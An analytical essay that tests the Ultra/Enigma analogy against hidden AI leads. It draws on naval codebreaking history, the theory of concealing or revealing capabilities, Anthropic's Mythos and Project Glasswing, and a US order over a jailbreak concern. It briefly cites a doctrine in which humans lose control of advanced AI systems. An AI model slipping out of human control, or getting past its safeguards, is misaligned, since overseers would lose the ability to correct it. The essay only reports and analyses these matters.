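# Where the Ultra analogy breaks down for hidden leads in AI

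## What Ultra was and why it is compared with hidden AI leads

Ultra was the Allied codename in the Second World War for intelligence from deciphered high-level Axis messages. Most of the work took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of Britain's Government Code and Cypher School. From 1941 the Allies regularly read orders, supply returns and position reports that German and Italian commanders believed were private, and the British government kept the secret for almost thirty years after the war. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite Ultra, or reason in a similar way, when they ask what a company or state could do with an AI system far better than its rivals suspect.

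### From radio signal to report

Much of Ultra came from messages enciphered on Enigma, a portable machine that all the German armed services used. When an operator pressed a key, a current ran through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three wired wheels called rotors. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard by another path to light a lamp under the enciphered letter. The rotors turned as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently from one keystroke to the next. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history that the US National Security Agency distributes, lists what the recipient needed to decipher a message: the same rotors in the same order, the same ring settings and plugboard connections, and the same starting position. German units took most of these settings from a printed key list with a new line for each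 day.

There are 60 ways to fill Enigma's three rotor slots from a set of five rotors, and each arrangement has 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions. Ten cables can join letters on the plugboard in about 1.5 × 10^14 ways. An eavesdropper therefore faces roughly 1.6 × 10^20 combinations, before counting the ring settings.

Polish mathematicians were the first to break Enigma. In 1932 Marian Rejewski worked out how its rotors were wired, using equations and documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. Poland read Enigma messages for years without telling even the French, and shared its methods with Britain and France only on 25 and 26 July 1939, weeks before Germany invaded Poland.

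At Bletchley, Alan Turing built on this with a method that started from a "crib", a piece of guessed text. One German outpost in North Africa regularly sent the phrase *Keine besonderen Ereignisse*, "nothing to report". Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself, so a codebreaker could slide the phrase along an intercepted message and rule out every position where a letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the message. Each remaining position gave a string of letter pairs that the correct settings had to reproduce.

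A machine called the bombe then searched for those settings. It ran through the rotor positions, and at each one an electric current traced the consequences of a guess about a single plugboard connection. At a wrong position the consequences usually contradicted one another, the current spread to all 26 wires of a test register, and the machine moved on. If the current didn't reach them all, the machine stopped, and the operator wrote down the position for checking. Nobody had to search the 10^14 plugboard arrangements, because deduction from the crib ruled out nearly all of them. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, added a board of wires that used the fact that plugboard swaps run both ways (if A becomes E, E becomes A). According to Wilcox, this cut the surviving positions from thousands to a few.

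Testing a crib, or guessed piece of plaintext, with a bombe still works against Enigma. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used this method to break a wartime message that had remained unsolved (Schneier, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*). The model guessed that the text contained the place name ROSENOW twice in a row, wrote a software bombe, and ran the crib through it.

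The bombe handled one step in a longer process. *The ‘Y’ Intercept Stations* describes how listening posts in Britain and overseas took down the Morse signals and sent them to Bletchley by motorcycle courier or teleprinter. Once the codebreakers had a network's settings for the day, they could read its other messages from that day. According to *running the bombe*, a typist entered each message on a Typex, a British cipher machine modified to behave like an Enigma, and the machine printed the German text on paper tape.

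That text was often garbled or incomplete. For army and air force messages, the staff of a section called Hut 3 translated it, checked names and units against a card index with hundreds of thousands of entries, and wrote a report. Strict rules limited guesswork, so an officer who thought a damaged place name was Dreux could not write just "Dreux", only "slight", "fair" or "strong indications Dreux". Special liaison units carried the finished report to the commander in a form that disguised its source. Hut 3 sent about 100,000 such signals during the war.

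All of this had to happen while the information was still useful, and often it did not. In the 1978 essay *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, Deutsch notes that before the summer of 1943 the codebreakers many times found the settings too late for anyone to act, and that a change of codes could make a line of communication unreadable for months. Deutsch adds that late decrypts still taught Allied commanders how their opponents thought, what they had and how they moved, so even a general who always received Ultra months late would have gained something from it.

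### How much it mattered, and when the public found out

People who compare Ultra with AI usually treat it as a decisive advantage, which is a stronger claim than the best-known assessment makes. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, rejected the idea that Ultra won the war by itself. It contributed nothing before the spring of 1941, by which time Britain had already survived the fall of France. Hinsley thought the Allies would have won without it once the Soviet Union had withstood the first German offensives and the United States had joined the war.

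Hinsley argues from particular campaigns that Ultra brought the Allied victory forward. In the four months to the end of June 1941, German submarines sank 282,000 tons of Allied shipping a month. Bletchley then began reading naval Enigma with little delay, the Admiralty steered convoys around the submarines, and losses averaged 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. In the summer of 1942, Ultra alone stopped the German general Erwin Rommel from exploiting his victory at Gazala and taking Egypt. Without these two successes, Hinsley reasoned, the Allies could not have invaded Normandy in 1944, and the landings might have slipped to 1946.

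This is counterfactual history, which Hinsley called a dubious exercise even while insisting on it. Its weak point is the assumption about what else would have happened in the extra years. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence, thought Ultra might have shortened the war by nearer three months, because the United States could have dropped an atomic bomb on Germany by August 1945. Either way, Ultra was a secret that changed the pace and toll of a war whose winners had other, larger advantages.

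The public learned of Ultra in 1974, when the British government lifted its ban and F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised Ultra's distribution, published *The Ultra Secret*. Parts of the story had come out earlier. A Polish historian revealed in 1967 that Polish codebreakers had broken Enigma before the war, and a French intelligence officer published a book on the Polish and French work in 1973. But readers still did not know the scale of the British and American effort, or how much of the war it had affected. Hinsley pointed out that until 1974 the standard histories had described events that Ultra shaped without being able to mention it.

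### What a hidden lead in AI would be

A hidden lead is an advantage over rivals who do not know that it exists or how large it is. In AI, it would most likely come from an internal model, meaning one that a lab uses itself but has not released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. These companies, called frontier labs, train models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far.

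Some gap between internal and public models is routine, since labs test a model for months before release. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay that AI Frontiers published in August 2025, give an example. OpenAI had just released GPT-5 while holding back another model that could reach gold-medal level at the world's leading mathematics competition. That model was unreleased but hardly hidden, because OpenAI had told everyone about it. So "secret" needs splitting up. A lab or a state can try to hide three different facts about a lead:

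- *That it exists.* Rivals believe they are level, or do not know that anyone has tried.
- *How large it is.* Rivals know they are behind but misjudge the distance. In AI one can measure that distance as a time lag, the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's level, or as a capability gap, how much more the leader's best system can do at one moment.
- *How the leader got it.* Rivals may know the result, and even its size, and still lack the method.

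In practice, one of these secrets can come out while others are kept. Between 1967 and 1974 a well-read person could know that codebreakers had once broken Enigma without knowing the scale of what followed. On 5 December 2026 the AI labs Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They had found them "in recent months", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI models find flaws in online data protection*, so for at least some weeks the public did not know that anyone had this knowledge. The labs revealed the first of the three secrets but kept most of the rest. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reported that they named no algorithm and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

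Which of the three matters most depends on the kind of advantage. For Ultra, existence mattered most, because a German signals officer who knew for certain that Britain was reading Enigma could have changed the cipher without understanding the bombe. A lab that learns of a rival's better model can't remove the rival's advantage that way. It has to build something as good, and knowing the method helps with that much more than knowing the model exists.

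### Who makes the comparison

Few writers on AI strategy mention Ultra. The clearest example is Laird (2026), *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, a Defense.info essay that presents Bletchley as an early version of today's contest over AI. The essay is mainly about organisation. Laird argues that the bombes mattered because skilled people, other intelligence sources and disciplined routines supported them, and that an AI model without similar support will disappoint, as the bombes would have.

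Secrecy is a smaller part of the essay. Bletchley's codebreaking was useful only while the enemy did not know which communications it had compromised, since disclosure could bring countermeasures, the steps a rival takes to make an advantage useless. Laird sees a modern parallel in proprietary model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), guarded training data and classified applications. The parallel with weights is loose, because if a company's weights leak, competitors can run the model, but the company's own copy still works as well as before. Laird also warns against the idea that one secret capability can win a war, and doubts that any side will keep an AI monopoly for long.

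Acharya and Delaney never mention Ultra, but they share part of the reasoning behind it. A company whose internal model speeds up its own research has good reason to keep that model to itself, because selling access would give competitors the same tool. They call such a hidden model America's greatest technological advantage and also a serious vulnerability, because a foreign state that wanted to move from close follower to leader would have to steal it rather than wait for the public one. Contrary to Bletchley's instinct for secrecy, they want companies to tell the US government more about their most capable internal systems, while protecting those systems better from theft.

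Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier and more forceful version of the theft argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American labs were close to handing their most important secrets to China. He wanted them to protect both model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical ideas behind a model, which could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power. His proposals included data centres cut off from outside networks and government vetting of research staff.

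Aschenbrenner's historical model is the atomic bomb. His case for secrecy opens with Leo Szilard and other physicists debating in 1939 whether to stop publishing on fission, lest Nazi Germany build a bomb first. Szilard feared that a rival would acquire the same ability, whether by its own work, by copying or by theft, while the codebreakers at Bletchley feared a countermeasure. Reading about fission would not have let a German physicist disable an American bomb, and a German who learned how the bombe worked would have had little reason to build one to read German messages. Writers who argue that a lead should be guarded like Ultra because it is valuable tend to conflate the two fears.

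A fourth work, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), explains why someone might expect a hidden lead in AI to matter more than Ultra did. It sorts expert opinion into three camps. One of them, the dominance doctrine, holds that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. On this view, the quality of a lab's best system will then determine how fast the lab progresses, so any gap will widen, and even a small lead can become impossible to close. The leader could then use its advantage to build weapons that disarm everyone else. The paper repeatedly quotes Aschenbrenner as a source for this view.

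The argument does not depend on secrecy or cite Ultra, but it makes secrecy more important, because if a few months' lead can become permanent, hiding it for those months is worth a great deal. The other two camps each reject a step in the argument. The extinction doctrine accepts the speed but expects humans to lose control of such systems, so the leader would not keep the advantage for long. The replacement doctrine expects AI to take over many human jobs without letting any one actor overpower the rest. Ultra fits the replacement doctrine best, since it shortened a war that the Allies would probably have won anyway. People who cite it to support the argument for a permanent lead are relying on a case that was less decisive than they need.

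### How to test a historical analogy

In *Thinking in Time*, a book on how decision-makers use history, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a procedure for comparing a past case with a present one. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) summarises it as listing what the two cases have in common, then listing how they differ, and only then asking what follows from both lists. The procedure works better with several past cases than with one.

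The order matters because similarities bring a case to mind in the first place. The Good Men Project recounts one of the book's examples. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman recalled Japan's move into Manchuria in 1931, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. The resemblance was real and supported resisting the invasion, but it was no use in deciding, a few months later, how far north to push once the invasion had failed.

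Hidden leads in AI are easy to compare with Ultra because in both cases a small group has a powerful technical advantage, machines produce it, and rivals do not know its extent. Atomic secrecy is a good second case because it guarded against imitation. The differences are harder to identify, and finding them requires specific properties to check against. Most of the comparison depends on five properties of Ultra, and AI could share some of them and lack others.

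1. The enemy could disable it. A new cipher or an extra rotor was enough. When German submarines returned to the north Atlantic in the autumn of 1942 they were using an Enigma key that Bletchley could not read, and Allied losses rose steeply until the codebreakers got back in that December. The German navy did this damage without ever establishing that anyone had broken the old key.

2. It was narrow. Ultra told the Allies what certain people had written on certain radio networks, and other means had to do the rest. In May 1941 British forces had full details of the German plan to attack Crete in good time and still lost the island, though they made the Germans pay heavily for it.

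3. It expired. Most settings lasted a day, and access to a whole network could vanish overnight. Bletchley read the German army's Enigma in North Africa from mid-September 1941, lost it around the start of December, and recovered one of the keys only in the middle of the following April.

4. It was hard to see. Listening to a radio signal leaves no mark on the transmitter, so the Germans could detect Ultra only through what the Allies did with it. The organisation behind it was not small, either: by History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*, the staff at Bletchley grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by the start of 1944.

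5. Governments alone held it. Poland, France, Britain and the United States shared the methods or the results among themselves, and the Soviet Union learned of the break through John Cairncross, its agent at Bletchley. A private firm, the British Tabulating Machine Company, built the British bombes, but it built them to the government's order. It had no rival codebreaking business of its own, no customers for the decrypts and no investors waiting to hear about them.

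## What a rival can do once it learns of the lead

On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic and Mediterranean U-boats a new four-rotor Enigma, the M4. Bletchley had been reading U-boat messages with little delay since the previous summer, but after the change it could not read them regularly again until December.

The German navy interrupted Allied codebreaking by changing its own equipment, but nobody can disable a rival's AI model that way. This difference largely determines how much a leader loses when its secret gets out.

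### The blackout of 1942

The fourth rotor was only part of Bletchley's problem. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* reports that Bletchley had already worked out the new rotor's wiring in December 1941. But the Atlantic U-boats also got a separate cipher, which Bletchley called Shark, and the German navy brought in a new edition of the codebook that shortened weather reports.

Bletchley needed the codebook to get cribs from weather reports. A U-boat encoded its report with the book, enciphered the result on Enigma and sent it. The German weather service then sent out the report's contents in its own cipher, which Bletchley could read. With a copy of the codebook, the codebreakers could reconstruct exactly what the U-boat had typed into its Enigma. They could no longer do this once the new edition came into use, and the bombes didn't work without cribs.

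In *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, Sale attributes the blackout mainly to a shortage of machines, because Bletchley had no four-rotor bombes and too few three-rotor ones to work through the extra combinations. The way the blackout ended suggests that Erskine is right to stress the cribs. On 30 October 1942, British sailors took the new weather codebook from the sinking U-559. After hundreds of bombe runs, Bletchley found that U-boats left the fourth rotor in a neutral position when they reported the weather, which made the M4 behave like the old three-rotor machine.

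The Germans had a stronger countermeasure than the one they used. A bombe could at that time test 60 rotor orders in about 17 hours. If the U-boats had used all 26 positions of the fourth rotor, the same search would have taken 26 × 17 = 442 hours, or about 18 days. They did not, and on 13 December Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats, six months before the first four-rotor bombes entered service.

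Germany could shut Bletchley out by issuing a new codebook, without introducing a new machine. On 10 March 1943 a third edition of the weather book cut Bletchley off again, and the codebreakers feared they would be unable to read the messages for months. They got back in after nine days because U-559 had also carried the codebook for reporting convoy sightings, and those reports made good cribs too.

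The Naval Historical Review counts 129 ships sunk in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August. The blackout can't account for all of these losses, since German codebreakers were reading British naval ciphers in the same period. Erskine estimates that reading Shark again probably helped to save between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December 1942 and January 1943, which is a better guide to its value than the summer's losses.

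Germany did all this because of a suspicion. The website Cipher Machines and Cryptology describes how Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, grew uneasy as their results fell. German military intelligence told him that nobody could break Enigma, but he still insisted on better security.

### Why Germany went on trusting Enigma

The Germans had good evidence from the first months of the war that Enigma had been broken. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a top-secret history that the National Security Agency declassified in 2007, describes this evidence and what they did with it. After conquering Poland, they found decrypted German messages among captured papers, along with records of exceptionally large salaries for two mathematics students. Captured Poles said they had broken the machine.

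None of these prisoners could, or would, explain how. The officers who later talked had been too senior to know the details, and the Germans never questioned the young mathematicians who did. German cryptographers therefore had to guess, and they found one real weakness: operators enciphered each message's starting position twice, and an enemy could sometimes recover the settings from the repetition. But the attack seemed to need either a special machine or a long operation with punched cards, and they doubted that Poland had managed it. They tightened the procedure in early 1940 as a precaution, raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten, and stopped worrying, but Bletchley was using its first bombe by that summer.

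Office politics also limited who saw the evidence. An army officer named Kempe kept the captured documents and told Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst at the armed forces high command, only that they proved the break. Fenner, who had been involved in developing the plugboard, never saw the papers, and even after the war he would not state the Polish success as a fact.

In August 1943 the German navy again had reason to suspect that the Allies were reading its messages. During part of that month, Allied forces turned up at every one of the U-boats' planned meetings at sea. German military intelligence also passed on a warning that the Allies were currently reading the orders to U-boats. The warning came from the agent it considered its best in Washington, who held a high position at the Navy Department. The German navy left the matter unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason.

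This was more reasonable than it looks now. The Allies usually sent an aircraft to "find" a U-boat before attacking it, so the loss had a visible cause. They also did have radar and captured key lists. The German navy eventually accepted that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but concluded that this was possible only with captured or betrayed keys.

The German navy suspected a traitor, so it responded largely by protecting its key lists. The Germans investigated people with access to the keys, divided messages among many more keys, and introduced codewords known only to an officer on each boat. Meyer notes that these measures made the codebreakers' work much harder, even though the diagnosis was wrong. A reflector that operators could rewire was a greater threat to the codebreakers, but the army found it too much trouble, the navy never used it,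 and the air force used it incorrectly. By 1944 users had orders not to send secret information over Enigma. The Germans never doubted Tunny, a teleprinter cipher that the Allies were also reading.

Precautions like these set Bletchley back considerably. Ratcliff reports in *Delusions of Intelligence* that in March 1944 it solved the keys for a little over half of a selection of more than 100,000 messages, which excluded naval Enigma. The share was 62 per cent for the air force but only 30 per cent for the army. Ultra survived years of German suspicion, but a German cryptographer who understood the method would probably have ended it, because that person could have shown the generals which change was worth the trouble.

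### The same mistake on the Allied side

Britain was slow to doubt one of its own ciphers. The British and American navies used Naval Cypher No. 3, a system of codebooks and enciphering tables, to direct Atlantic convoys. In the first half of 1943, German codebreakers read much of this traffic soon enough to make use of it. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a US Navy history, describes how the Allies found out.

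On 18 February 1943 the German command rearranged several lines of U-boats within half an hour, and the boats went on to attack convoy ON 166 with great success. American codebreakers who were reading the orders feared that the Germans had broken the Allied cipher. They could not prove it until mid-May, when they matched details in three German messages to particular Allied dispatches. The Allied navies replaced the cipher on 10 June, 16 weeks after the first alarm. By November the same codebreakers had proved that the Germans were reading its successor, No. 5.

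Part of the delay came from ambiguous evidence. A U-boat that "expected" a convoy might have learned of it from an agent, an aircraft or a known sailing schedule. The only conclusive cases were in doubly enciphered officers' messages, which were the hardest to read, and the American codebreakers had no access to the routing orders they needed for comparison. The history also acknowledges a "natural reluctance" to order an expensive change without certain proof.

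London had evidence too. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, taken from a Government Code and Cypher School report, lists six messages in No. 3 whose contents appeared in German signals between two and twenty days later. The report is dated 18 June 1943, eight days after the Allies changed the cipher.

The Allies in this case could read many of their attacker's orders and still needed months to be sure that their own cipher was broken. It is not so surprising, then, that the Germans, who never broke the Allies' best machine ciphers, never became certain about Enigma. But at any point, either side could have changed its cipher once it was convinced, and the enemy would have had to start again. German codebreakers needed five to seven months to make good progress on a new codebook.

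### When states reveal a secret capability

Some military capabilities, unlike tanks, may not work at all once the enemy knows about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. A state can't deter anyone with a capability it keeps hidden. If it demonstrates the capability, the enemy may find a countermeasure. Announcing it without proof is safer, but the enemy may think the state is bluffing.

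Green and Long argue that whether a state should hide or reveal a capability depends on two variables. The first is uniqueness, meaning whether the state has or could get another way to do the same job. The second is the adversary's likely response, meaning whether it could counter the capability, how cheaply, and whether its institutions would act. A state should hide a capability that is irreplaceable and easy to counter, but can reveal one that is replaceable and hard to counter.

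In the early 1980s, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. It seems to have kept the programme secret because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily, though this account comes from East German intelligence. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio to expose Moscow's lies. The ability to intercept this radio traffic was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist overhauling their communications.

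By this test, Bletchley was right to conceal its lead, because the Admiralty had no real substitute for reading U-boat messages and Germany could easily have introduced a new codebook. The wartime inquiries also support the less obvious half of the second variable, a rival's willingness to respond, since the German forces had the means but often lacked the will.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long tested their theory on the long American effort to track Soviet missile submarines and found that it held. In the 1960s the United States hid how well it could track the submarines because it feared the Soviets would build quieter ones. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, the Soviets built quieter submarines, and the United States took years to recover even some of its lost ability. Green and Long chose this single extended case themselves, so it is better evidence that their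 two variables can explain a decision than that they usually do.

A state can also disclose only part of its lead. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, draws on this case to advise states to show what a weapon can do but hide the technical data. Holmes adds that total secrecy can also hurt military performance, because people who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions tend to use it badly. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, suggests that a state might also disclose a weapon to push a rival into spending money on defences.

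Neither of Green and Long's variables accounts for the possibility that the adversary builds the same thing. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, addresses this risk of diffusion, the spread of a technology to others. The concern is that showing a capability to an adversary also shows that it is worth having. The stealth case partly answers this, since the Soviets learned what the aircraft could do without learning enough to defeat them. But a government can hide how a capability works and still reveal that it exists, which may be the most useful fact for a rival with good engineers.

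The spread of the capability to rivals hardly mattered for Ultra, but in AI it may matter more than countermeasures because every competitor wants roughly the same kind of model.

### What a rival gains from knowing about a better model

A lab that learns for certain that a competitor has a much stronger internal model can try to build a similar one. The news helps a little, because it shows that the result is possible and that more spending in that direction might be worthwhile. The lab can also try to steal the model's weights or the ideas behind it. A government that learns of the model can also strengthen its defences against whatever the model is good at, or regulate the company if it has jurisdiction over it.

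Sabotage is the closest a rival state can come to changing the cipher, because corrupting the model or wrecking the data centre would take the advantage away. But the state would have to attack someone else's facilities and risk retaliation, whereas Dönitz could order a fourth rotor for his own U-boats' Enigma machines without that risk.

Hiding the existence of a better model also does little to protect a lead, because competitors already assume that one exists. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files from the AI company Anthropic, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. The company confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers and called this "standard practice across the industry" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*).

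The draft was more informative about the model's capabilities, describing Mythos as larger and more capable than anything Anthropic had sold and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A competitor that had assumed Mythos was a routine improvement now had reason to doubt it.

Keeping a frontier model's existence secret would matter more if rivals believed that the country behind it had no serious AI programme, or that the company had fallen years behind. They would learn a great deal from discovering the model, and might start guarding against theft or attack from a direction they had ignored. The leading labs can't hide in this way because their rivals are already watching them.

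### Announcing an ability and withholding it

Twelve days after the leak, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. Bletchley could not have announced that it was reading Enigma, however well it guarded the bombe, because Germany could then have changed its ciphers.

Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it for the same purpose. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

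Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Anthropic published details of some flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company had the description in April.

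Green and Long's second variable explains why Anthropic treated the model and the individual flaws differently. A rival that learned of the model could do nothing to it, so the company could describe it freely. Any attacker who learned of an unrepaired flaw could exploit it, so the flaw had to stay secret until a patch was out. The United States handled its stealth programme in a similar way, showing the effects and withholding the details, but it wanted Soviet radar to stay as it was, whereas Anthropic wanted the owners of the weak systems to repair them.

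The announcement still gave competitors a target. When Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Nobody knows how much longer they would have needed without the news. Restricting access at least kept them from using the model freely and collecting its answers to train their own.

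Anthropic did not withhold the ability for long. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the first model of this class for general use, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. Fable 5 routed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards, at the same time.

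The strongest reaction came from Anthropic's own government. On 12 June the United States ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable the models for every customer to comply. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration of the jailbreak had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

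Anthropic shut down access to Mythos after a US order that Bloomberg called unprecedented (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The US government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

This order was the closest anyone came to switching the model off, and only a government with legal power over the company could have issued it, not a foreign competitor. It followed from the public release rather than the April announcement, and it cut off customers but let Anthropic keep the model. A lab that sells its model has to accept this risk, but it can avoid the risk by hiding the model entirely, for as long as the government doesn't know about it.

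### Narrow uses that a warned rival could block

Ultra is a much better guide once the leader starts to use its model against particular targets. A state might use an internal model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos Preview to find a way into a rival's air defence network. The rival owns that network and can repair it. Green and Long make a similar point about a case without AI, the reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles electronically before launch. If North Korea understood which weaknesses these techniques exploit, it could fix them and the techniques would stop working. The same is true of the cryptographic weaknesses that AI labs found in 2026, since people who use a weak algorithm can switch to another.

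After a rival repairs one flaw, the model can look for another. Bletchley had no such fallback in 1942, when a new codebook left its bombes with nothing to work on. Repairing many flaws is also slow. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic said that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them. A rival that learns in general terms that its software has many flaws may take years to act. The German army was similarly slow to respond and did not bother with the new reflector.

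A rival that knows there are models that can find software flaws can defend itself without knowing which flaws the leader has found. It can scan its own systems with the best model it has, replace old software and disconnect whatever it can't repair. The leader's model stays as capable as before but has less to attack. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the hope that software owners everywhere would take these steps. A state that meant to use such a model for attack would want its rivals to leave their systems exposed, so it would still have Bletchley's reason for secrecy.

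## Narrow knowledge and general ability

Someone who finds a way into a rival's air defence network still needs aircraft to fly through the gap. Allied commanders likewise needed ships, aircraft and troops to act on what they read in Ultra intelligence.

A general AI system can do some of the work itself, and in many fields at once. A lead in such systems could therefore be worth more than Ultra was, but hiding it would also mean giving up far more.

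### Crete, May 1941

Late on 6 May 1941, Bletchley sent Cairo and Crete the outline of a German plan to take Crete from the air. Parachute troops would seize Maleme, Heraklion and Rethymno, where the island's airfields were. Aircraft would bring in more troops, and heavier units would follow by sea. The Germans expected to be ready on 17 May. Churchill thought the decrypt so important that he wanted the commanders to have its actual text, as *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* (2016) recounts.

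Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, puts the Crete garrison under Major-General Bernard Freyberg at 42,547. Only about 22,000 Germans landed during the battle. Freyberg also knew roughly what the Germans would do, but he still lost the island in under two weeks.

The attack began on 20 May and went very badly for the Germans on the first day. About 9,500 of them landed by parachute and glider, and they suffered more than 1,800 casualties. The defenders held on at Heraklion and Rethymno, but at Maleme only 989 people, 620 of them New Zealand infantry, were guarding the airfield. Their commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Leslie Andrew, held Hill 107, which overlooked the runway. NZHistory's *The Controversies* describes how Andrew wrongly came to believe that the Germans had overrun two of his companies, and withdrew from the hill during the night. The Germans occupied it in the morning without a fight,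 and their transport aircraft began landing reinforcements. Beevor argues in *Crete* that a single platoon beside the airfield that morning would have forced the German commander to admit defeat.

Andrew could not have learned from Ultra where his own companies were. He needed working communications for that, and the defenders had few. Some battalions had only one wireless set, and the first bombing attack knocked out the telephone network. Richter (2013), in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, blames the defeat on German control of the air and on Allied officers who waited for orders that often could not reach them, two problems that Ultra could not fix.

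It might also have helped by showing Freyberg how close the Germans were to failure. Their troops on Crete were in radio contact with headquarters in Athens, which knew this by the evening. If Freyberg had known too, he might have counter-attacked at once. But *The Battle of Crete 1941*, a study of the signals, finds no Ultra report of the German losses on 20 or 21 May. The warnings that Maleme had become the main objective began about a day after the Germans had decided on it.

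The same study argues that Ultra made no difference to the battle. British commanders had picked out the airfields as the likely targets long before the decrypt. Beevor says in an interview with WW2History that the brigadier in charge seven months earlier had identified every dropping zone the Germans would use. Freyberg's orders of 3 May, which divided the garrison among the airfields and the main harbour, also came before the decrypt.

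Ultra may even have misled him. On 13 May Bletchley sent a longer summary that mixed what the Germans had written with British estimates, without clearly separating the two. It put the invading force at 30,000 to 35,000, with 10,000 coming by sea. He already feared a landing from the sea, and this looked like excellent evidence for keeping troops on the beaches. The Germans actually tried to send two battalions in small sailing vessels, and the Royal Navy destroyed one convoy and scattered the other.

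Hinsley judged Ultra more favourably and thought the completeness of the signals had made the invasion extremely damaging for Germany. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that most of the troops were already in place, though advance notice of the date must have had some value. Hinsley also recalled that, for the first time in the war, people at Bletchley felt strongly that commanders had not used their intelligence properly, though in retrospect he thought they had possibly been wrong.

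### Whether secrecy tied Freyberg's hands

Freyberg's son Paul offered a different explanation in *The truth about Crete*, a 1991 letter to The Spectator. He wrote that his father had understood the German plan perfectly well but had orders not to act on it. No field commander could act on Ultra alone, because the Germans might then work out how the British knew. General Archibald Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, had explained both Ultra and this rule to Freyberg on 30 April.

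According to this account, a staff officer brought Freyberg an update on 11 May and repeated the order. Freyberg sent him back with a warning that Crete could not be held unless the rule changed, because most of the troops were along the beaches instead of near the airfields. Wavell replied on 13 May that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than risk Ultra.

If this is right, Britain lost Crete because it protected the secret. But the evidence is thin on the crucial point. Paul Freyberg wrote that he had a letter from Wavell dated 8 May, but did not claim to have the one of 13 May. For much of the rest he relied on what his father told him shortly before dying in 1963. Hinsley gave him some support, writing to him that the rules were, if anything, stricter in the spring of 1941 than later.

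Several of Freyberg's actions at the time fit the story badly. On 3 May, three days before the key decrypt, he told the commander of the Maleme sector to adjust his troops' positions and strengthen the airfield's defences. Stubbs found that nobody made any significant changes in the 17 days between that order and the attack. So an order to reinforce Maleme already existed, and it could be explained without Ultra, because anyone could see that an airborne army would want an airfield.

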